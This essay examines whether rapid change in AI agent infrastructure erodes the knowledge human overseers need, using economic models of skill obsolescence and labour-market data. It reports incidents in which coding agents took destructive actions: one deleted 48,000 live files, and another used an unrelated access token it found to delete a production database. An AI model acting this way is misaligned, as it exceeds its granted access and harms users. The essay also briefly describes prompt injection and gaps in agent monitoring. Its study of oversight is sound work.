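# Does rapid tooling churn erode the human expertise needed to oversee AI agents?

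## What overseers need to know, and four ways that knowledge is lost

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. An overseer is a person responsible for inspecting, approving, correcting or stopping what the agent does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a job that people must be assigned to and trained for, and considers it effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

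Overseers need to understand the software an agent acts through, and that software changes within months. Their knowledge may be going out of date faster than they can replace it. If so, oversight could fail while looking the same from outside, because people would still approve actions and file logs but could no longer tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Whether this is happening, and whether the pace of change is the cause, are empirical questions.

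### The software around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus "software scaffolding", such as tools, communication protocols and memory. Agent infrastructure is the software around the model: frameworks, tool protocols, permissions, sandboxes (closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach), logs and evaluation tools. A framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is reusable code that handles the order of steps, tracks the agent's state and connects it to tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

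Faults in this layer often don't crash the software, so an overseer cannot count on an error message. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, classified 5,669 bug reports that developers had filed against five frameworks between January 2023 and March 2026. In 76% of them, the main symptom was that the software did the wrong thing, rather than crashing. About 92% of the bugs surfaced while the agent was carrying out its task, but that category covers reasoning, decisions and tool calls, so the figure does little to help an overseer decide where to look.

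### Following one deletion

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old test files. The model receives the request and a list of available tools, then produces a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool, `delete_file`, and the path of the file to delete. No file has been deleted yet. An overseer can read the request, the proposed call and, in some products, the model's written reasoning. At this point, they mostly need to know about models. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), models follow instructions that turn up in the material they read, and they cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. The overseer therefore has reason to ask whether the idea of deleting this file came from the developer's request or from something else the model read.

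The framework then parses the text, matches the name to a real tool and passes the call on. At this step an overseer can check the configuration to see which tools the agent has, which folder it works in and whether a failed call runs again automatically, but they must know where this framework keeps its settings and what the defaults are. Zhu and colleagues found that bugs clustered around interfaces, configuration, parsing and the conversion of data for storage or transmission, which is where a file path could be corrupted.

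If the tool sits behind MCP, the application that runs the agent (the client) sends a `tools/call` message to the program that offers the tool (the server). An engineer can read the tool's name and arguments directly in that message. The server may also label the tool as read-only or destructive, and the protocol treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive by default. But the labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, as the March post points out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. An overseer who sees "read-only" therefore needs to know who runs the server and what this client does with the label.

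The permission check comes next. The Model Context Protocol specification's section on such calls, *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the client show the call's inputs first. So a dialog lists the files, and the developer clicks yes or no. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about such decisions and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69% said they were less likely to allow file deletion than other requests, and 32% said they check which file a request names.

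Knowing a folder's name may not be enough to judge whether it is safe to delete. In September 2026 a coding agent deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes while rebuilding a testing environment. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, identifies the agent as Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated junctions, which are pointers to separate locations on the disk, as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. Anyone approving that deletion from a list of folder names would have had to know what a junction is and suspect that some were present.

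Finally the server deletes the file and returns a result, and the software records the step. The recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and tool calls is the agent's trajectory, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares to the execution trace that programmers use to debug ordinary software. An overseer who reads it afterwards must know where the product stores it and what it leaves out. If the agent writes and runs a small script that deletes hundreds of files, the trajectory may show only a single command. The monitor in *AgentSpy* (2026) captures what such scripts do because it runs outside the agent's process. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history can also show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient. Reading the record is also slow. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three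 user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which plain action traces were cumbersome to check and an interface designed for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that does not

Some of what an overseer has to know along this route stays true much longer than the rest. This durable knowledge carries over between tools and includes how links between folders work, how to keep a backup that one command cannot destroy, and who should have access to what. The 48,000-file case called for this kind of knowledge, none of which is specific to AI.

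Overseers also need general knowledge of how agents work. For example, a tool call is only a proposal until a program executes it, models can follow instructions they find on a web page, and a trajectory may be incomplete. This knowledge applies across products. It is harder to say how long it will remain true, because it depends on how people design agents, and they have not been designing this kind for long.

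Tool-specific knowledge holds for one product or version. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, lacked a crucial piece of it. In April 2026 its coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) hit a credential mismatch in a test environment, searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but all Railway tokens of that type had full permissions, including deletion. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that if the company had known this, "we would never have stored it" (quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent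 "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about the details, some of which come from the chatbot's own account, and reports that the data was eventually recovered.

Anyone trained in access control would know to ask what a token can do before leaving it in a file, but only someone who knew Railway's tokens could answer. If most inspection works like this, overseers with durable knowledge will still know what to ask long after their knowledge of specific tools is out of date, and the harm will depend on how quickly they can look up the new answers. Crane's team had never known what the token could do, though, so PocketOS is not an example of knowledge going out of date.

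### Four losses

Tooling churn is the rate at which developers change, replace or withdraw agent infrastructure. Its direct effect is obsolescence, which means that a person still has a skill but it is no longer useful because the technology changed. For example, earlier versions of MCP opened with a handshake between client and server and had a session identifier, the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, so an engineer could reconstruct an incident by searching for it. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the identifier, according to the release post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026).

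The log settings also changed. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client used to set the level of detail with a separate command, but now each request must carry its own setting, and a server must not send log messages for a request that lacks one. An engineer who follows the old procedure may receive no log messages and could easily mistake the empty log for an uneventful run. When an agent needs approval, the server now replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the original call with the person's answer attached. *Non-Blocking Human-in-the-Loop Agents* (Caldeira, 2026) explains this design for developers. Engineers can still collect related events and read them in order, but they need to link those events by a different identifier. According to the release candidate's post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the new version standardizes the names of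 tracing identifiers so that one trace can follow a call from the application to the server and any systems behind it.

Skill atrophy is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, and it can happen even when the technology doesn't change. Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Gaube and colleagues list reduced practice among the causes of deskilling and cite, among other work, a study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. With agents, an example would be an engineer who once read shell commands fluently but, after a year of approving them at a glance, no longer notices a wildcard that matches every file in a directory.

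A newcomer may never have learned to read those commands. This is failed skill formation, in which a person never acquires a skill because something else, such as an AI assistant, did the work that would have taught it. Salerno and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better at completing their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

A firm also loses knowledge when people leave, even though their own skills are intact. Suppose the engineer who wrote its permission rules takes another job. The rules stay, but the firm no longer knows why a certain folder is off limits or which exception she meant to be temporary.

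Atrophy, failed skill formation and departures would continue even if tools stopped changing, but churn could make them worse. An overseer facing an unfamiliar log format may hand the checking to another tool or a second agent, as 39% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents already do for various reasons, and so get less practice. Newcomers have less reason to study an interface closely if they expect it to be gone next year, and when the tutorials are out of date, it is easier to ask the assistant. As versions multiply, fewer people know each one, so a firm loses more knowledge when one of them leaves. These are conjectures, and some of them could run the other way, since relearning a tool is also practice and a new version puts newcomers and veterans on a more equal footing. The right remedy depends on which loss a firm is suffering. Good release notes, for example, help with obsolescence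 but not when an engineer is out of practice.

### Users, engineers and auditors

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight across many tasks, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. For agents, these are roughly the jobs of the user who approves an action, the engineer who inspects and adjusts the system, and the outside auditor.

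Users experience churn as a moved dialog or a changed default, and many see little beyond that. They can get by without protocol details, but they need to know whether a click approves one command or every similar command from then on. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The researchers warn that people tend to overrate themselves on such questions. Users who start with little tool-specific knowledge can't lose much of it to churn.

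Engineers have the most knowledge to lose, because they write the permission settings, read the raw logs and repair integrations after a breaking change (one that stops code or procedures written for the earlier version from working). They are also the best placed to keep up, since release notes are written for them and they get practice in their daily work. Even so, the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set limits for agents in advance with only limited information about how the agents worked.

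Auditors come in later, from outside, and may visit several firms. They may have to read records from versions that a firm no longer runs, so their old knowledge stays useful even as they need to learn more. For example, the July revision of MCP deprecated its built-in logging, which means the feature still works but is due to be withdrawn after at least twelve months. Until then, an auditor can find both the old log messages and their replacements, sometimes at the same firm.

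### The claim as a chain

The claim that churn undermines oversight has four links:

1. Agent infrastructure changes quickly.
2. The knowledge needed for inspection changes with it.
3. People cannot relearn in time.
4. They therefore miss faults that they would otherwise have caught.

Release histories are the evidence for the first link, but counting releases does not establish the second. A single release that moves the log settings makes some of an overseer's knowledge outdated, but a hundred releases that fix small bugs may not.

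The third link depends on how fast tools change, how fast people relearn them, and how many tools each person oversees. MCP's last two revisions came eight months apart. An overseer who needs two weeks to catch up after each revision is behind about 6% of the time. If the same person oversees ten tools that each change at that pace, a new revision arrives every three and a half weeks on average, and catching up takes more than half of their working time. The two weeks and the ten tools are invented figures, and real ones would have to come from studies of how long people take to relearn.

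The best evidence for the fourth link would compare how well people with current and outdated knowledge find the same faults. Overseers also miss faults for other reasons, such as haste and fatigue, so missed faults alone don't show that churn is to blame. Technical limits could also prevent some harm even when overseers' knowledge is outdated. The MCP maintainers advise developers to rely on sandboxes and network controls for hard guarantees, and a sandbox that blocked changes outside the test folder could have prevented the September deletion whether or not anybody knew about junctions. But sandboxes are also agent infrastructure, and somebody has to configure them, so part of the burden of keeping up would move from the person who approves each action to the person who sets the limits.

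## What economic theory predicts when skills go out of date quickly

Since the 1970s, economists have modelled how people respond when technology changes. Some relearn, some stay with the old technology, others never take up the new one, and wages change in response to these choices. The claim that people cannot relearn in time assumes instead that they and their employers carry on as before. Much of this work is about vintage human capital, which is skill that is tied to one generation of technology and loses value when a new generation replaces it. The models describe careers and firms in general, and some of their assumptions fit the overseers of AI agents badly.

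### Learning as an investment

In *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, Rosen (1975) treated a person's knowledge as a kind of capital that costs something to acquire, earns an income and loses value. He distinguished obsolescence, which occurs over calendar time as research and new production methods make older knowledge wrong or useless, from depreciation, which occurs as a person's health and mental capacity decline with age. Neither is the same as skill atrophy. Rosen could not separate obsolescence from depreciation in his data, so he estimated a single combined rate.

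Rosen also pointed out that new knowledge sometimes adds to old knowledge or makes it easier to learn, instead of making it obsolete. When a subject becomes easier to learn, veterans know as much as before, but newcomers can match them with less effort, so only the veterans' relative position worsens. Some change in agent infrastructure is probably like this. For example, an engineer who learns MCP can connect an agent to many tools without studying a separate protocol for each.

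In Rosen's model, every job combines work with a chance to learn. A trainee's job offers a lot of learning but pays less than the trainee could earn elsewhere, and the difference is the price of the learning. The model assumes that knowledge is useful at many firms, that employers pay in proportion to it, and that it loses value at a constant rate. Workers choose the sequence of jobs that gives them the highest lifetime earnings. They keep learning up to a critical age, then stop and let their knowledge lose value, because acquiring more would still take time and money but knowledge is worth nothing to them after retirement.

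In this model, existing knowledge also makes further learning easier, which makes obsolescence harder to measure. Rosen fitted his equations to the 1959 earnings of white male high school and college graduates in the United States. He found that if knowledge goes out of date quickly but people relearn efficiently, their earnings over a career look the same as if it goes out of date slowly and they relearn less efficiently. Steady wages are therefore weak evidence that knowledge lasts. At any given rate of loss, the estimates showed college graduates learning more efficiently than high school graduates. If the same holds for overseers, a good part of the value of durable knowledge is that relearning takes less effort. For example, an engineer who understands tracing in general only has to find out which identifier the new version uses.

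### Staying with an old technology

In Rosen's model, workers have one general stock of knowledge. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) instead treats skills as specific to each technology. In this model, new technologies keep arriving but many beginners still learn older ones, and the number of skilled people using a technology peaks some time after it appears.

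*Experience vs. Obsolescence* (Kredler, 2007) models workers who live for two periods. In the first they learn the skills of one technology, and in the second they use that experience as "managers". A newer technology produces more with the same staff, but more people have experience with an older one, and beginners are more productive when they work alongside them. Learning an old technology can therefore be a sensible choice. It pays better at the start, although pay grows faster in a new one.

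When technology advances faster, skilled workers shift towards newer vintages. *Vintage Human Capital and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1986) presents an earlier version of the model, in which faster change also raises the relative wage of unskilled workers in every vintage. The market outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. In this model, therefore, rapid obsolescence alone does not lead people to learn too little. Anyone who predicts a lasting shortage of capable overseers has to identify something the model leaves out.

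One possible explanation is that old technologies in the model remain available for as long as anyone wants them. Overseers often can't keep using an old technology, because a hosting provider can switch off an old interface, and maintainers can stop fixing security holes in an old version of a framework. A pool of veterans is then no reason to learn the old version, since nobody can safely run it.

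Where people do have a choice, experts may be the last to move. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled a single user who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Each technology has a ceiling, so in the long run the user can only keep improving by switching to better ones, but every switch costs some expertise, and a bigger leap costs more. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, set out the mathematics. Expected output with technology generation *n* is

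γⁿ × (1 − σ² − *v*)

where γ is the improvement from one generation to the next (1.2 means 20%), σ² is random noise that nobody can remove, and *v* is the user's remaining uncertainty about how best to use the technology. Practice reduces *v*. A switch changes it to α*v* + *s*, where α*v* is the part of the old uncertainty that carries over and *s* is the uncertainty that the new generation adds.

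For illustration, suppose γ is 1.2, σ² is 0.1, α is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, and start from generation zero. An expert with no remaining uncertainty produces 0.90 with the old technology. If she switches, her output falls to 1.2 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 0.84. A novice whose uncertainty is 0.3 produces 0.60 with the old technology and 1.2 × (0.9 − 0.15 − 0.2), or 0.66, with the new one. If both care only about their next result, the novice switches and the expert doesn't. Once the novice has mastered the new technology, he produces close to 1.08, compared with the expert's 0.90.

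The expert errs by being too impatient to accept 0.84 for a while in order to reach 1.08 herself. Karp and Lee prove that overtaking never happens if users are patient enough. They also prove that forward-looking firms upgrade whenever short-sighted firms would, and usually in other situations too. Forward-looking firms do this even though they know their output will drop at first.

When a firm runs agents, the temporary drop may be worthwhile for output, but it also means a period of weak inspection, and the people exposed to the agents' mistakes did not agree to it. In some versions of the model, a firm can also come out ahead by upgrading repeatedly without ever becoming expert at anything it uses. This is a success in the model because only output matters there. But in oversight the expertise is the safeguard, so the same firm could be highly productive and still supervise its agents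 badly.

In the model, the same person also experiences both the gains and the losses from switching. In practice, a development team may choose a new framework for its features while someone else has to relearn how to read the logs. The team has little reason to consider that person's lost expertise, so it may upgrade sooner than it would if it had to do the inspecting itself.

### Half-lives and hours

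None of this gives a sense of scale. A skill half-life is the time in which a body of skill loses half its usefulness. If skill declines at a constant rate *d*, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*dt*), and setting that share to one half gives

*d* = ln 2 / half-life

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, a one-year half-life means a loss rate of 0.693 a year, and a five-year half-life means 0.139.

Rosen's estimates implied loss rates of at least 10% a year for college graduates and 15% for high school graduates, or half-lives of at most 6.6 and 4.3 years. (He compounded once a year, which gives slightly shorter half-lives than the formula above.) He called these half-lives implausibly short and blamed limited data, among other things. *Human capital depreciation and job tasks* (Walter and Lee, 2021) found much slower loss in German survey data from 1984 to 2017, where the wage advantage from education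 shrank by the equivalent of 1.1% to 1.4% of wages a year. At that pace, half of the advantage at the start of a career would be gone after 20 to 25 years. Both studies measure whole educations, which include a lot of durable knowledge, so neither shows how long knowledge of a single framework lasts. The half-lives in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose an inspector must know 200 interfaces, such as log formats, permission settings and tool definitions, and needs three hours to relearn each one after it changes. Keeping up with all of them takes 200 × *d* × 3 hours a year, where *d* is the annual rate at which each interface changes. With a one-year half-life, that is about 416 hours, or 23% of an 1,800-hour working year. With a five-year half-life, it is about 83 hours, or 5%.

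The first figure is based on about 139 rounds of relearning, because some interfaces change more than once in the year and she relearns them each time. If she instead relearned everything in one session at the end of the year, when half of her original knowledge would be out of date, she would have 100 interfaces to relearn and would need only 300 hours. But on average over the year, 28% of what she knew would be out of date.

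The burden varies a good deal with the number of interfaces and the time each one takes:

| Interfaces | Hours to relearn each | Hours a year, six-month half-life | Hours a year, one-year half-life | Hours a year, five-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 208 | 104 | 21 |
| 200 | 1 | 277 | 139 | 28 |
| 200 | 3 | 832 | 416 | 83 |
| 400 | 1 | 555 | 277 | 55 |
| 400 | 3 | 1,664 | 832 | 166 |

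The rows with one hour per interface could represent an inspector who has an AI assistant to read the release notes and explain what changed. For 200 interfaces and a one-year half-life, that cuts her upkeep from 416 hours to 139. But developers have the same assistants and can use them to write and replace tools faster. If the half-life fell to four months as a result, her upkeep would return to 416 hours. The example also assumes that she understands as much after an hour with an assistant as after three hours without one, which experiments would have to test.

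She could save time by relearning an interface only when an inspection requires it. This makes sense for the many interfaces she will rarely encounter, but she has to notice that something has changed, and a sign such as an empty MCP log is easy to overlook.

A constant rate also describes breaking changes poorly, because knowledge of one interface usually becomes obsolete all at once rather than by a few percent a month. For example, searching for an MCP session identifier worked until the July 2026 revision, then stopped working on systems that adopted it. A half-life makes more sense as an average over many interfaces that change at different times, but interfaces that share a framework or protocol tend to change together.

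Suppose one release a year breaks 60 of the inspector's 200 interfaces and nothing else changes. Averaged over the year, the loss rate is 0.3, the half-life is 2.3 years and the upkeep is 180 hours, but she has to do all 180 hours as soon as the release comes out. That is four and a half weeks of full-time study, and until she finishes, she is inspecting agents with partly outdated knowledge. Advance notice helps a great deal because she can relearn the interfaces before the old version disappears. A long deprecation period may therefore do more for oversight than a lower average rate of change.

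A constant rate also implies that an interface unchanged for twenty years is as likely to change next month as one released last week. That is hard to believe when comparing long-established shell commands with experimental agent features.

### Whether keeping up pays

Having enough hours is no help if nobody wants to spend them on this. Suppose a skill is worth *v* a year while it is fresh and loses value at rate *d*, and that people discount future benefits at rate *r*. Adding up the shrinking benefits over an unlimited future gives a total value today of

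*v* / (*r* + *d*)

With *r* at 5%, a skill that never went out of date would be worth 20 years of its initial annual value. A five-year half-life reduces this to 5.3 years, and a one-year half-life to 1.3.

Suppose learning to inspect a framework properly costs $20,000 in an engineer's time, and the skill saves the firm $8,000 a year while it is fresh. The training is worth about $42,400 to the firm if the skill has a five-year half-life, but only about $10,800 if the half-life is one year. The firm should pay for the training only if the half-life is longer than about two years. An engineer deciding whether to study in her own time can make the same calculation, using her expected pay rise instead of the firm's savings.

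As tool-specific knowledge becomes shorter-lived, durable knowledge becomes relatively more attractive, so a person who declines to learn a framework may still learn something else. *STEM Careers and Technological Change* (Deming and Noray, 2018) cites two models of this kind. In one, by Gould and colleagues, workers invest in general education as insurance against obsolescence. In the other, by Krueger and Kumar, faster technological change raises the optimal subsidy for general education relative to vocational education. Overseers might therefore become better at access control and debugging while knowing less about any given framework. That would improve some inspections, but PocketOS could not have worked out from general knowledge what its token could do.

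The formula also changes what Rosen's model implies about age. In the model, workers stop learning near retirement because they have little time left to use what they learn. Someone two years from retirement would get less than a tenth of the full value of a skill that never went out of date, but about 77% of the full value of a skill with a one-year half-life, because most of that value comes in the first two years. When skills go out of date this quickly, a 63-year-old and a 25-year-old have fairly similar reasons to learn this year's log format, although the older engineer's time may cost more, which could still change the decision.

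The analysis so far has assumed that the firm receives the whole benefit of the skill, but much of the benefit of oversight goes to other people. When PocketOS lost its live database, the car rental firms that relied on its software stood to lose too. Suppose the inspector in the $20,000 example prevents $30,000 of harm a year, of which only $8,000 would have fallen on her employer. If her skill has a one-year half-life, her training is worth about $40,400 in total but only about $10,800 to the firm, so the firm will not pay $20,000 for it even though the training is worth doing.

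With a five-year half-life, the firm would still ignore the same $22,000 of harm to others, but it would pay for the training because its share of the benefit would cover the cost. Fast obsolescence can therefore make a previously harmless mismatch of incentives harmful. This is a plausible response to the optimistic conclusion of Chari and Hopenhayn's model, in which no such harm to others arises.

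Rosen also recognised that when one person's learning creates knowledge that others can use, its value to society may differ from what the learner earns from it, and private incentives can then affect how obsolescence itself unfolds. He set this problem aside because he was studying individual behaviour. The problem arises when an overseer discovers that a new log format omits certain deletions and publishes the finding, because every firm that uses the format benefits but only one of them paid for her time.

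Even the firm's own share of the benefit from good oversight may be hard to measure. A good overseer prevents incidents, but a manager looking at a year with few incidents cannot easily tell whether the overseer was skilled, the agent was reliable or the firm was lucky. If the manager underestimates the overseer's contribution, the wage will be too low.

### How people and firms could adapt

Economists usually expect a skill shortage to raise wages until enough people learn the skill. In *Experience vs. obsolescence* (Kredler, 2014), the returns to skill are highest in young technology vintages, where skill is scarcest, then fall as the vintage ages and vanish when it goes out of use. Deming and Noray similarly describe the shortage of science and technology workers as a shortage of new skills rather than of people.

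However, the raise must be much larger when a skill goes out of date quickly. To recover $20,000 of training, an engineer needs a wage premium that starts at about $3,800 a year if the skill has a five-year half-life, and about $14,900 if it has a one-year half-life. Employers will pay that if the skill is worth it to them. If the skill mainly benefits people outside the company, wages may never rise enough to cover the training, however scarce the skill becomes.

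Newcomers could also fill the gap. Nobody has years of experience with a protocol released last month, so a recent graduate can learn it alongside a veteran with little disadvantage. This fits Chari and Hopenhayn's finding that faster change raises the relative pay of unskilled workers. *The economics of has-beens* (MacDonald and Weisbach, 2004) shows that if older workers find it uneconomic to update their skills, a few young, highly paid people can even come to dominate an occupation. The paper offers architecture as a likely case.

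That would both help and hurt oversight. Newcomers start even with veterans on the details of the new protocol but behind them on durable knowledge, some of which takes years to build. A young specialist might know every field in an agent's log and still approve the deletion of a folder without suspecting that it contained a junction to another directory. If older engineers leave because updating their skills doesn't pay, teams lose the experience that would have prompted someone to check.

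Specialisation looks more promising. In the upkeep example, four inspectors who each keep up with all 200 interfaces at a one-year half-life spend a total of 1,664 hours a year. If each covers 50 interfaces instead, the total falls to 416 hours, or 104 each. An outside inspector can reduce the hours per firm further by using the same knowledge at several firms.

Two things limit the saving. First, faults can cross the boundaries between specialists. Four specialists could each check one step of the deletion traced earlier, find nothing wrong, and miss the fault. Second, specialisation leaves a firm more exposed when someone resigns. In the example, nobody left would understand 50 of the interfaces, and a replacement would need at least 150 hours to catch up.

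Firms can also delay adopting new versions. The adoption lag in Chari and Hopenhayn's model and experts' reluctance to switch in Jovanovic and Nyarko's both slow workplace change, however quickly new versions are released. A firm that skips every other version may have to relearn an interface only half as often as one that adopts them all, while others find the faults. But skipping versions makes each leap bigger, and in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model a bigger leap destroys more expertise. And firms can wait only while someone still supports the old version.

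### When a shortage would last

A single burst of change cannot cause a lasting shortage of expertise, since people eventually catch up. A shortage can last only if breaking changes keep coming and firms can't or won't postpone them. Overseers could then stay behind because they have too little time to learn or because learning isn't worth it.

Time is a weaker constraint than the hours in the table suggest, because a firm can divide 200 interfaces among more people. As long as someone can relearn each one in three hours, the problem is the cost of staff. Hiring more people does not help when a skill takes longer to learn than the tool lasts. That is unlikely for facts such as where a log is stored, but quite possible for judgement that comes only with use, such as a sense of how a framework tends to fail. If that judgement takes a year of daily work to develop and firms replace the framework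 every year, nobody will have it, whatever wage firms offer. In Chari and Hopenhayn's model, managers depend on their technology still being in use in the second half of their lives.

AI assistance could ease this constraint if it helps people develop judgement faster as well as look up facts faster. It could make the constraint worse if it speeds up tool replacement more than it speeds up learning. Durable knowledge also matters, because people have less judgement to rebuild when more of what they learned from one framework applies to the next.

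The second route, where learning isn't worth the cost, doesn't require such rapid change. It requires only that the half-life of skills be short enough that the employer's own benefit no longer covers the cost of training, and that nothing make the employer account for the harm to others. In the example above, the benefit fell below the cost at a half-life of about two years. Liability for the harm, or a rule requiring competent inspection, would raise the break-even wage an employer would pay.

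These two routes would look different in labour-market data. If employers want overseers but can't find them, the data should show high wages, unfilled vacancies and large premiums for people who know the newest tools. If employers don't value the skill enough to pay for it, there may be no vacancies and no premium. Wages and job adverts could then look normal even though fewer people could inspect an agent properly than the public would want.

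## How fast technical skills lose value in the labour market

Economists who track pay and job adverts find that the value of a whole technical education fades over decades, while demand for a single tool can collapse within a few years. Writers on technical careers often claim that half of what an engineer knows goes out of date in five years, or in two and a half years for software, but neither figure appears to rest on a measurement. The economists' findings are about what employers will pay for, and a person's ability to inspect a system may not depend on that.

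### Where the half-life figures come from

People were describing technical knowledge as having a half-life by the early 1960s. Time magazine reported that "by one estimate" new engineering graduates had a professional half-life of about ten years, so half of what they knew would be obsolete in 1973. Another Time article, on schooling paid for by companies, gave the ten-year figure as fact. Engineers were also worried about obsolescence. *The Dilemma of Technical Obsolescence* (Boulgarides and San Filippo, 1967) connected it to a "knowledge explosion" and discussed who should act to prevent it.

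A September 1971 newspaper article, *Working world's obsolescence*, gave a shorter half-life of four to seven years for the knowledge of someone who had graduated in engineering in 1960, and added that this knowledge would be obsolete after eight to fourteen years. The second range is double the first, but if knowledge decayed like a radioactive element, a quarter of it would still be useful after two half-lives.

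Smerdon's *Lifelong Learning for Engineers*, an article written before 2000 on behalf of a National Academy of Engineering committee, reports that "a group of experts" had estimated a decade earlier that the half-life of an engineer's technical skills was 7.5 years in mechanical engineering, 5 in electrical engineering and 2.5 in software. Smerdon named neither the experts nor their method, and he added that the numbers were surely even smaller by the time he wrote.

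Later writers repeated the figures and sometimes changed them. Stephens, who ran a training company, gives about seven, five and two years in *Continuing Education for Technical Staff*. Kreiner's *Combating Obsolence* (2006) uses two and a half years for the time after graduation at which engineers who don't update their skills fall behind, and puts the half-life itself at under ten years. Morson Edge's *Talent shortage to talent obsolescence* (2026), which comes from a recruitment firm, gives 2.5 to 5 years for many technical skills and says that AI and software skills go out of date even faster. In New Electronics' *Engineering Knowledge Half Life*, an engineer describes first seeing a two-year figure on a website that was selling training, then finding others ranging up to eight years.

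So the popular figures are the opinion of unnamed experts, probably from the 1980s, and none of the writers in this chain cites a measurement. The figures are also hard to believe if taken literally. With a half-life of two and a half years, a software engineer who learned nothing new for a decade would keep only 6% of her useful knowledge. That may be true of her knowledge of particular products, but it can hardly be true of what she knows about networks, access control or debugging.

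Wage-based estimates of how fast skills and education lose value vary widely. Walter and Lee list earlier studies with annual losses ranging from 0.4%, for schooling in Spain in 2002, to 17%, in work on Britain and the Netherlands. They attribute the range to differences in method, period and data. Even the highest estimate is below the 24% a year that a two-and-a-half-year half-life would require. In Walter and Lee's own German data, education lost value faster in jobs centred on analytical tasks such as programming than in jobs centred on dealing with people.

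### What employers ask for

A more direct approach is to look at which skills employers request. Deming and Noray (2020) did this in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, the published version of their 2018 working paper, using 22.7 million job adverts from 2007 and 2019. The adverts came from Burning Glass Technologies, which collects them from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. Its software had sorted their wording into about 15,000 skills, from "problem-solving" to JavaScript, and the average advert listed nine skills.

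Deming and Noray called a skill "old" if it appeared at least 1,000 times in job adverts in 2007 and by 2019 had vanished or become a fifth as common. They called a skill "new" if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and was absent in 2007 or had become 20 times more common since then. They compared adverts by the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, so that a change in who was advertising would not look like a change in skills.

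About 29% of job adverts in 2019 listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% in computer and mathematical jobs and below 20% in teaching, law and social services. About 16% of the computer and mathematical adverts from 2007 had listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Changes in specific software accounted for roughly a third of the skill turnover across all jobs. Python and R were among the fastest-growing skills, while Adobe Flash and the Solaris operating system were among those that declined.

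The 47% includes any advert with at least one new requirement, even if the other eight are the same as before, so the share of individual requirements that were new is smaller. For the same reason, far fewer than 16% of the individual requirements in the 2007 adverts had become obsolete.

Their main measure takes account of every skill. For each occupation, they found the share of adverts that listed a skill in each year and added up the differences, ignoring whether each was a rise or a fall:

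SkillChange = Σ |share listing the skill in 2019 − share listing it in 2007|

Deming and Noray's measure of skill change adds up how much each skill's share of an occupation's adverts rose or fell. If Python went from 10% of the adverts to 40% and Flash went from 20% to none, the two changes would add 0.5 to the occupation's score. Deming and Noray also corrected for changes in the total number of skills that employers listed. Computer occupations scored highest, at 4.8. The average was 3.0, and schoolteachers scored 1.6.

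About 41% of job adverts in computing and engineering asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or required twelve years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for beginners to 24% for jobs that required four or more years.

A measure like this could miss much of the change in the skills that overseers of AI agents need, because its labels are coarse. An employer advertising for MCP experience would have used the same words before and after the July 2026 revision, even though an engineer who reconstructed incidents from session identifiers had to learn another method.

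### A race between learning and obsolescence

To explain what such turnover does to a career, Deming and Noray built a simple model in which a worker's pay in year *t* of a career is

*w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1)

*w* is the career's wage per unit of skill, *H* is what the worker learned at university, *a* is how much she learns each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The middle term grows as she learns, and the last term shrinks as her knowledge goes out of date.

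In this example, two careers both have *H* at 1 and *a* at 0.1. The first has a starting wage of 1 and replaces 1% of its tasks a year. The second starts at 1.3, which is 30% more, but replaces 5% a year. After ten years, a graduate in the second career earns 1.56, compared with 1.81 in the first, although she has learned just as much. The model is harsh in applying the same loss rate to everything a worker knows, including durable knowledge.

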